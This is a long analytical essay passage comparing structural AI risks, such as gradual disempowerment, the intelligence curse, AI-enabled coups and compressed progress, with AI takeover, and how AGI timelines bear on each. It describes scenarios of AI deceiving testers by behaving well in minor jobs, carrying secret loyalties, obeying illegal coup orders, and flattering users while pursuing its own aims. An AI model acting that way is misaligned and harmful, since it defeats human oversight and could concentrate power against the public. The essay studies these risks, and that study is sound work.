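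Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Their best evidence is a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

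Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. This explanation is worrying for people after AGI, because rulers with automated police would have less to fear from the public. Oil states also still need some people to extract oil and run the army, whereas AI and robots could do those jobs.

The argument can be checked against government budgets. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when other states' budgets start to look like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's, with AI in place of oil.

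Norway is also the obvious counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person, and its citizens are among the best-off in the world. Drago and Laine answer that Norway was a stable democracy with capable, honest officials before it found oil, and that few countries can match it. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this decline. This should give Americans and Europeans some hope, but Norwegians still staff their own ministries and army, so the study can't show whether a democracy would survive if its government no longer needed people's work.

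Drago and Laine are much more explicit about timing than Kulveit and colleagues. They define AGI in terms of economically valuable work, as OpenAI long has. They cite company heads who expect it as early as 2026, and write that "there is a very real chance AGI arrives in the next few years". They say the loss of office work "isn't a 2050 or 2100 problem".

Drago had been bolder in the first version of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay on his blog. He thought AGI was more than 90% likely within twenty years and said even ten felt "way too long". He also expected that once AI that was better and cheaper than people at most economic activity became widely available, the outcome would become permanent in one to five years.

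The incentives would be the same if AGI came in 2060. Drago and Laine quote a guess by the researcher Matthew Barnett that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level before 2045 and a two in three chance before 2125. By that guess, the fall is as likely to happen between 2045 and 2125 as before 2045. Early AGI would undermine part of Drago and Laine's remedy. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful, which helps only if a fairly long time passes before AI can replace them.

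### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider who could stop someone from seizing a country. Today a plotter needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI could remove this check without anyone planning a coup at the start. In one of the paper's examples, a country's military buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders. Strikes and civil disobedience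 would then achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters needed just a few battalions because they stopped other forces from intervening. Secret loyalties like those feared in *AI 2027* could spread from an AI company's own models to the ones it sells to the military. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to hack an army's robots.

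A coup is only partly a structural threat, because somebody has to want power. But it doesn't require an AI that plots against people, and Davidson and his co-authors think the risk exists whether or not alignment succeeds. Successful alignment could even make a coup easier, as in the scenario's slowdown ending.

Militaries might refuse to buy robots that one person could command, because generals also know about the risk of a coup. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious but expects competition to weaken that caution. If millions of AI researchers are rapidly improving weapons, a country that delays could be left defenceless, and its leaders may dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. This argument is persuasive for a war or a very fast takeoff. If weapons improved over decades, a military would have much more time to test its robots and divide control of them among several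 officers.

Davidson and his co-authors note "broad disagreement" about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, and make no forecast of their own. They report that many researchers and industry leaders think this will "plausibly happen within the next 5 or 10 years", which they consider probable enough to prepare for. The systems they have in mind go well beyond AGI, since they must beat the best experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and control robots that can replace soldiers. They calculate that in 2030 an AI company could run one to ten billion copies of an AI that uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A later date would change that number, but human soldiers' power to refuse orders would be no less important.

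### A century of change in a decade

Forethought's earlier paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is mainly about speed. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's grows at least 25-fold, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. AI's growth has little effect on the total while AI does a small share of research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

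Progress would speed up by less than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, or about 2.5 times a year, because AI would still have to wait for experiments and equipment.

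In their conservative case, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times in a decade. (A later passage gives ten billion for what seems to be the same case, but ten million is enough for their conclusion.) Their allowance for experiments is a weak point because they chose it without deriving it, but it could be a thousand times bigger before the conclusion failed. They think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

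To show what rapid technological progress would demand of institutions, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

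The difficulty comes from technology speeding up while people still think and talk at the same pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of technological change at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions would also keep their old timetables, so an American president's four-year term would cover forty years' worth of new technology.

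At this pace people would have to settle the rules for space and digital beings, and decide how much to hand over to AI when competitors are doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who cite Kulveit and colleagues on this last question, also include AI takeover in their list of problems. They call it "still much more neglected than it should be" and don't present the other problems as a replacement for it.

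MacAskill earlier advised postponing such questions and leaving everything but alignment to an aligned superintelligence, and a sceptic could make the same argument. He and Moorhouse now reply that some of the choices will come too early for that. A politician or company head might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that followed.

Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but whichever country built superintelligence first would have no reason to share. The reply doesn't apply to every problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that most work on nanotechnology, for instance, can wait.

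MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of AI "far smarter than humans within the coming decade", and think AI will probably match the world's human research effort within two decades. In its newsletter, Forethought wrote that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". But the mechanism depends on how fast research speeds up after AI matches people, not on the year this happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an earlier start could even make the change slower, because if developers improved their algorithms sooner, there would be less room for a sudden burst later and people would have longer to react.

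### What would change if AGI came in 2060

| Argument | What AI must be able to do | What the writers say about timing | If AGI came in 2060 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replace people in almost every role | No date | The mechanism is unchanged |
| Intelligence curse | Most economically valuable work | A real chance within a few years | Same incentives, with more time to keep workers useful |
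| AI-enabled coups | Beat top experts and replace soldiers | Many people expect it within 5 or 10 years | Still possible wherever AI replaces soldiers and officials |
| Century in a decade | Almost all research | Probably within two decades | Still follows if research then speeds up as much |

All four arguments therefore need AGI only eventually. Two also depend on how quickly AI improves after that. A century of progress in a decade requires AI research effort to grow very quickly once AI matches human researchers. A coup by a small group with exclusive access to the best AI is more likely if one developer gets far ahead, which a fast takeoff would make easier. Neither condition follows from an early date, since AGI could arrive in 2028 and then improve slowly, or arrive in 2060 and improve greatly within months.

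The writers' recommendations depend much more on near AGI than their threat models do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major agreements about space by around 2027, and point out that the last important one has lasted nearly sixty years. If AGI is a decade away, the next agreement may still be in force when companies start to compete for asteroids, whereas diplomats would have decades to revise it if AGI came in 2060. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against AI-assisted coups in place before AI can help with one, so they say preparation must start now. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could accept their whole account of how a coup would happen and still reasonably work on something else first.

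### What the order of publication shows

| When | Publication |
| --- | --- |
| 28 December 2024 | Laine's essay "Capital, AGI, and human ambition" |
| Soon afterwards | Drago's first essay on the intelligence curse |
| January 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
| 11 March 2025 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| 3 April 2025 | *AI 2027* |
| 15 April 2025 | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
| Later in April 2025 | Drago and Laine's full series |

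The publication of *AI 2027* can't have prompted the four works that came out before it. The scenario cites the intelligence curse, presumably from Drago's essay, so some influence ran in the other direction. The coup paper appeared only twelve days after *AI 2027*, too soon for such a long work to have begun as a response. Drafts of *AI 2027* could still have influenced these works, because the scenario had many early readers and some of the other writers may have been among them.

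Company forecasts could have helped lead the writers to the subject, since the dates Altman and Amodei gave in autumn 2024 were already public. Drago and Laine cite the heads of AI companies directly, and the series links to Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan. The coup paper mentions industry leaders too. These citations show that the writers found the forecasts useful for persuading readers, but not that the forecasts led them to the subject.

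There is hardly any evidence that *Gradual Disempowerment* depended on expectations of near AGI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* on drugs and biomedical progress, but not for its date for powerful AI. They trace their idea through older works, including a 2020 work by Critch and David Krueger on AI systems' combined effects on society. Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was therefore working on this kind of problem when surveys of AI researchers still put human-level AI around 2060. Shorter timelines may have helped the idea find an audience. In July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

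Progress in AI is another possible cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of forecasts because it also shortened the forecast timelines. In his first essay, Drago describes a message he received the day after OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024. The sender, a software engineer who had refused to use an AI coding tool because they believed it couldn't be better than they were, wrote of starting to feel "a little cooked".

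MacAskill comes closest to saying outright that shorter timelines changed what he worked on. When the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked him on its podcast why he was focusing on the intelligence explosion now, he first mentioned the "crazy advances" in AI. He then said, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines", explaining that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

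## Whether short timelines favour structural threats or AI takeover

MacAskill became more interested in problems that would remain even if nobody lost control of AI because he now expected AGI sooner. Someone with the same forecast could just as reasonably decide to work only on preventing a takeover. AGI arriving soon probably makes both kinds of catastrophe more likely. Which risk increases more depends mostly on how fast AI improves after AGI and how fast people put it to use.

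### The case for structural threats

The simplest argument is that short timelines leave less time to adapt. A country that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages could use thirty years' notice to try out other taxes, drop the ones that failed and phase in the rest. If it had only three years, it might manage one hurried reform before the revenue started to disappear.

If AGI arrives soon, workers may also lose their bargaining power before they can use it to win new protections, because strikes achieve little once AI can do the strikers' jobs. Those protections would have to be sturdier than today's. In a debate about gradual disempowerment, one defender of the idea pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who depends on her pension may starve if she loses it. A population living on dividends and benefits would be similarly dependent.

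A forecast with a specific date also makes life after AGI a practical question. Parents who expect AGI in 2028 rather than 2060 can't ignore it when their teenager picks a degree. The belief that current models are broadly aligned also draws attention to life after AGI, because it makes a takeover seem less pressing.

Having a date in mind for AGI explains why people would think about structural threats, but doesn't make those threats worse. Short timelines do worsen them by leaving less time to adapt, provided that people would have used the extra time well. When researchers expected human-level AI around 2060, most writers on the subject put off thinking about structural threats.

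### The case for takeover

Alignment researchers would also run short of time. Because AGI might arrive by 2030, Google DeepMind's safety researchers planned around methods they could add quickly. If such methods fail on more capable systems, developers may have no replacement ready.

If takeoff is also fast, misaligned AI could seize power before structural threats have time to develop, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

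Short timelines also make slow research less useful. A study of how long-term unemployment changes people's politics might need ten years of data. If AGI is three years away, that study would finish too late, but a new way of catching deceptive models could still be used on the systems that matter. If developers get alignment right, AI economists, lawyers and diplomats could help with whatever follows.

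These are decent reasons to put takeover first, but the argument about AI acting early depends on a fast takeoff, and AGI could arrive early without one.

### Three different lengths of time

People who argue about "timelines" often conflate the years until AGI, the years from AGI to superintelligence, and the years AI takes to diffuse through the economy. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 estimate put transformative AI at 2052, thinks conflating them hides most of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. She observes that even people who doubt that AI could cause extinction often now expect AGI within ten years, but she suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

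As a test, Cotra suggests imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology changes little, and then centuries' worth of technological progress arrives within months or even days. On what specialists call the slow view, AI must first automate its own physical production too, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

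The table below uses invented numbers. Takeoff and diffusion both start from AGI, and "diffusion" means the time until AI does most paid work.

| Years to AGI | Years of takeoff | Years of diffusion | Superintelligence exists | AI does most paid work | Which comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | Year 3 | Year 17 | Superintelligence, by 14 years |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | Year 17 | Year 7 | Loss of most work, by 10 years |
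| 30 | 1 | 15 | Year 31 | Year 45 | Superintelligence, by 14 years |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | Year 45 | Year 35 | Loss of most work, by 10 years |

With a one-year takeoff, superintelligence arrives while most people still have jobs and governments still need their taxes. If it is misaligned, it could take over before either changes. With a fifteen-year takeoff and quick diffusion, people spend ten years with little economic leverage before any superintelligence exists, long enough for the intelligence curse to set in. Moving AGI from year 2 to year 30 delays everything by 28 years without changing the order.

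If AGI is *T* years away, takeoff lasts *S* years and diffusion lasts *D* years, then superintelligence arrives in year *T* + *S* and AI does most paid work by year *T* + *D*. The gap between them is *S* − *D*, which does not depend on *T*.

This account is too simple. A fast takeoff would help a small group with obedient AI seize power, not just a misaligned AI. A slow takeoff doesn't prevent an AI takeover, since a misaligned system could wait. Superintelligence would presumably also speed up diffusion, shortening the fifteen years in the table.

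The three lengths of time are also related. Lifland argues that an early superhuman coder implies easier later stages, which would make a short takeoff more likely when AGI comes early. But Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are often forecasting a milder version of it, which has further to go before it becomes superintelligence. An early date is therefore some evidence of a fast takeoff only if the forecaster uses a demanding definition of AGI.

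### How structural risk can rise while its share falls

Shorter timelines could make structural catastrophe more likely and still make it a smaller part of the problem. Here is an invented calculation:

| | AGI in 30 years | AGI in 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of takeover | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of structural catastrophe if there is no takeover | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of structural catastrophe overall | 90% × 20% = 18% | 70% × 40% = 28% |
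| Chance of either catastrophe | 28% | 58% |
| Structural share of the total | 64% | 48% |

If AGI is near, the structural risk rises by ten percentage points to 28%, but the takeover risk rises by twenty points, so the structural share of the combined risk falls from 64% to 48%. For the share to stay at 64%, the chance of structural catastrophe if there is no takeover would have to reach 77%. Short timelines therefore "favour" structural threats only if the word refers to the absolute risk rather than the share.

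The share is also a poor guide to what people should work on. Suppose a research programme could cut either risk by a quarter when AGI is three years away. Cutting the structural risk from 40% to 30% lowers the total from 58% to 51%. Cutting the takeover risk from 30% to 22.5% lowers the total only to 53.5%, because some of the worlds that escape takeover then suffer a structural catastrophe. The structural programme does more good here even though its share of the risk has fallen. The answer would be different if a quarter of the takeover risk were much easier to remove.

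### Davidson's doubts about gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important separate threat. He spent a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and concluded in rough notes that the most convincing versions of the threat either need misaligned AI or leave a few humans in charge. He could imagine everyone losing power even if developers solved alignment, but guessed that this was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

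Davidson and some of the paper's other readers point out that the profits would still go to human owners. Davidson adds that superhuman AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, or governments could tax away more than half.

Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. Dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. If alignment works, truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose everything. He doesn't see why so few people would compete so hard that they all lost.

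Kulveit answered that much depends on what "alignment" means. He means AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks people could lose power even if every system met that standard. An institution can collect money in somebody's name without giving that person any say over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say over what it collects and can't spend the proceeds. Earlier kings had a good deal of say over what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution in the same way, while the politicians nominally in charge approve whatever it proposes.

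A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. The objection makes the history a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, but it doesn't answer Kulveit's point that institutions can ignore a nominal owner, however he became powerless.

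Davidson also tried to write the best version of the argument. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds more firms adapting their models for customers. In his scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them, and those who hand over the most decisions get ahead. They come to believe it's fine for AI to pursue its own preferences, since this justifies what they are already doing. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AI that gives its owner a tiny benefit and spends over 99% of its resources on its own aims. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but the AI in it is misaligned even though it never plots to seize power.

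Sceptics made related arguments when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. One thought people would probably keep control as long as AI didn't lie egregiously, nobody gave it strong property rights before it was fully aligned, and there was no world war. Owners and politicians would then see when their systems were causing disaster. The same sceptic asked for a concrete story, in which each step seemed plausible, where AI ended up filling space with things no human wanted, rather than one where a few shareholders ended up very rich.

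One of the paper's co-authors accepted much of this. He expected the condition about property rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition rewards firms that let AI make decisions. He also said he cared about gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it raises the risk of takeover, as a race between companies does. If he is right, structural threats and takeover overlap. My calculation above treats them as separate, so it would count a takeover that began with years of careless delegation entirely under takeover.

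### What it costs to keep humans in charge

In another exchange, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument described two teams of humans and AIs competing for power. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Team A wins because it accepts fewer constraints, and its humans lose control.

A sceptic replied that if alignment works, Team B's AI can pursue power in the same way and still let humans decide how to use what it gains. The extra cost is keeping people alive, and feeding everyone on Earth takes only about 1% of world output.

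If alignment doesn't work yet, Team B has to stop and fix it. The sceptic supposed that B was equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that a month of extra safety work had a 50% chance of success. To finish first, B needs a lead of more than one month, and the chance of that is two in six. Because the safety work must also succeed, B's overall chance is one in six, compared with one in two if it had needed no delay.

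That is a big loss, but the sceptic called it a failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment. The two sides disagreed about whether safety work delays careful teams once or with every new generation of AI. If one month's work is enough, careful teams that survive the delay can keep up afterwards. If each generation needs another month, they fall further behind each time, and the structural argument is much stronger.

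Nobody has aligned a superhuman system, so nobody knows which of these is right. Shorter timelines leave less time for safety work before the race becomes close.

The people in these debates didn't divide neatly by when they expected AGI. One reader gave about a 40% chance to gradual disempowerment or to extreme power concentration with a loss of democracy, and perhaps a 10% chance to a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. Davidson considered power-seeking AI much more worrying than gradual disempowerment. The participants disagreed mainly about coordination, ownership and the meaning of alignment.

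### Two phases

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats the threats as sequential in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, AI is better than people at essentially everything, and people have to find a stable arrangement in which they still control the future. He regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome for any world that gets through Phase 1.

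Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues should also have stated the assumption that more and more AI systems will act without any owner's direct control, because owners who insist on approving decisions will lose to owners who don't. The result would be the same even if the systems obeyed every instruction they received.

Mowshowitz also points out that "gradual" may not mean slow. Another writer's summary of the paper suggested a timescale of five to ten years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He quotes a researcher known as davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult, but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. By that estimate, people could live for a decade or more after losing control for good.

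Phase 1 comes first, which is a reason to prioritise alignment when time is short. But if Phase 2 may end within a few years of starting, people need to prepare for it before it begins.

A more pessimistic argument holds that even a smooth takeoff would end badly. It assumes that early superhuman AI is fairly nice, that people can control it for a while, and that defensive technology stops most disasters, but that nobody completely solves alignment. Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, and at least one line of them will try to spread as far as it can. Once the solar system runs out of unclaimed resources, the lines that spread most aggressively own the most, and ordinary humans probably die out within 10 to 80 years.

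The argument holds only if nobody stops those lines in time. Superintelligences that cared about people might well agree to stop them, and the author accepts that this would be a solution. They would have to do it early, though, because digital minds could go through hundreds or thousands of years of thinking and evolution in one calendar year.

One reader preferred handling problems as they arose to planning for them in advance. The reader argued that someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 might have predicted steamships and trains but not all their consequences, and that trying to plan for everything could have made things worse.

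### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Davidson's most practical objection is that people could deal with gradual disempowerment when it appears. They would have years to study what was happening, with powerful AI to help, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may be impossible to stop by the time anyone notices it. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of superintelligent AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would be working on alignment. They would either solve alignment or turn out to be badly misaligned, which is the ordinary takeover problem. Both arguments suggest leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

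Davidson's argument is better than the older case for postponing everything because it excludes coups and takeovers, where delay is most dangerous. MacAskill's objection that someone could seize power with AI well short of superintelligence therefore doesn't apply. But the argument still has three problems.

People can lose the ability to respond to a threat before they recognise the need. When organised crime slowly takes over a city, gangs intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, so each crime makes the next harder to punish. By the time everyone agrees that the police must act, they may no longer be able to. Lobbying by AI companies could weaken regulators in the same way.

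People might also not ask for the truth, or might ignore it. Davidson imagined companies that could build truthful AI but didn't offer it on certain topics because it made them look bad. He thought this wasn't very likely, since AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it and employees would want honest models for themselves. Other readers pointed to climate change, where scientists have explained the danger for years and governments still haven't done enough. Better advice would not fix that if the obstacle is what governments want.

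One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a superhuman diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty that no human could have designed. They might also invent cleverer threats and race to commit to them first, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap. Davidson is fairly optimistic about coordination because he expects only a handful of states and companies to matter. But his own best version of the argument includes a case where coordination fails because one country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting its code and training data, and neither country will allow that because the inspector might take secrets home.

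How long people can safely wait depends on the time between getting aligned AI and making irreversible choices. That interval depends on takeoff and diffusion, so an early AGI date alone doesn't determine whether waiting is safe.

### Structural worries without near AGI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about structural risks for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

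Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people and organisations to use the product. Each stage has its own speed limits. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had been relying on doctors who had already spotted the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

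Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned AI would ever get much power, because organisations would first test it in less important jobs. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips when its owner asked for them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory.

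Trying AI in less important jobs first protects against clumsy AI but much less well against deceptive AI, which would behave perfectly in those jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detecting deception is an engineering problem and that developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals. But their reply depends on that advantage lasting as models get better at deception, which their argument about adoption doesn't show.

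"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy become "far more important" than catastrophic risks. It considers these harms extremely serious but probably not existential. The paper reaches this position by expecting slow diffusion and no takeoff, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that structural concern depends on short timelines.

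In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view doesn't require AI progress to stall. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is enough to show whether they are right. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

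The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it well enough without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Scott Alexander mostly talked past them in his response. He treated self-improving AI as a central question, but they hardly discuss it because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, where a better design can't remove them.

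In 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply, suggested that the original essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true, and called for urgent work on governance and alignment. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with the Princeton view that AI's effects on work looked normal so far, since unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. But he did not think AI's dangers were normal, because it develops abilities that even its makers fail to predict, and he thought this could justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies release.

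Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never based their case about misuse on slow diffusion. They argued that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", and that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

Some users adopt AI much faster than others, which complicates any forecast that assumes a single diffusion time. Hospitals may take twenty years to adopt a tool that criminals use within a week. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has seen it. Slow adoption in the wider economy therefore protects people's jobs and bargaining power for a while, but gives much less protection against a misaligned model inside the company that built it.

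The choice between threat models affects policy as well as research, because some defences against one threat make the other worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched developers might contain a dangerous superintelligence, but it would give those developers more power. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading AI more widely and strengthening defences throughout society, and they admit that this could release something uncontrollable if they are wrong about superintelligence. They expect a compromise between the two approaches to work badly, though they think greater transparency would help in either case.

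## Post-AGI research and planning in 2025

Between April and December 2025, AI companies, academics and a new charity started or expanded work on what should happen to society after AGI. Most of this work was hiring, research and discussion. The only sizeable sum anyone announced was for research grants, and no government took on a legal duty.

| When | What | What it committed anyone to |
| --- | --- | --- |
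| April | Google DeepMind advertises for a post-AGI researcher | One salary |
| June | Anthropic starts its Economic Futures Program | Research grants of up to $50,000 each |
| June | A congressman announces an AGI Safety Act | Nothing yet, as he was still working on the bill |
| July | Post-AGI workshop in Vancouver | Discussion |
| September | Economists' workshop at Stanford | Research papers |
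| December | Post-AGI workshop in San Diego | Discussion |

### Google DeepMind's job advertisements

In its April advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, Google DeepMind named three subjects: the path from AGI to superintelligence, machine consciousness, and AGI's effect on "the foundations of human society". The researcher would study economics, law, health and education, and find ways to measure AI's effects on society. Computer scientists, political scientists, sociologists and philosophers could all apply.

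Google DeepMind dropped machine consciousness from a later version of the job advertisement, which was taken down on 2 October, and changed almost nothing else. By March 2026 it wanted a different kind of scientist, who would look for scaling laws for groups of AI agents, design tests for AI that is better than any human, and forecast technical progress. Applicants needed a doctorate in computer science, mathematics, physics, cybernetics or neuroscience. Experience of research on AI's wider effects was now an advantage rather than a requirement.

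The March advertisement also mentions an existing "interdisciplinary post-AGI research team", so this may not be a retreat from social questions. The company may have hired its social scientists first and then wanted a technical colleague for them. The April post also covered structural risks, which the company's safety researchers had set aside that same month.

Google DeepMind gave no date for AGI in any version and didn't explain why it was hiring then. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* pointed out that no leading company had shown it was on the brink of AGI, and that talk of AGI is useful marketing. Google DeepMind was still recruiting for the subject eleven months later, which suggests that the work was real, even though one salary is a cheap way for Google to look confident.

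### The Vancouver workshop

On 14 July, Jan Kulveit, the University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud and two of their co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* held a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" alongside a machine learning conference in Vancouver. An equilibrium here is an arrangement that society could settle into and stay in. In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers asked which good equilibria, if any, are stable, and whether aligning each AI to one person would be enough to solve the world's coordination problems.

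Joe Carlsmith, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a talk on whether people with good values can compete with rivals who care only about power. He began a longer version, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025), by conceding that human workers can't compete with AI, which will do nearly every job more efficiently once the technology is good enough. Some people expect lasting demand for human priests and poets, but Carlsmith noted that this assumes the customers still have money.

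Human values might compete even if human labour can't. For example, when parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. AI could earn money and fight wars for people in the same way. Alignment research tries to make AI obey people. Carlsmith asked what could still go wrong if AI did obey, and he thought this question was the cleanest way to state the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

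Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides pay for arsenals that neither wanted. Both lose, so both have a reason to agree to stop, and better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. He was fairly optimistic about this problem.

The problem is harder when one competitor is happy with the ruinous outcome. Usually a good agent can copy a bad agent's strategy. A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally built. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith's counterexample is "locusts", agents that want only to spread and consume. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would copy that, and nobody could negotiate a truce with the locust,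 because it likes burning things.

Small advantages in growth rate compound. Suppose two groups start out the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9% because it spends a little on art and leisure. The first group will be about 2.5 times as large as the second after a century, and nearly 100 times as large after five centuries.

Carlsmith listed other handicaps for good agents. They may refuse to lie or steal, have frail human bodies to protect, or stop to ask whether a strategy causes suffering when a rival does not.

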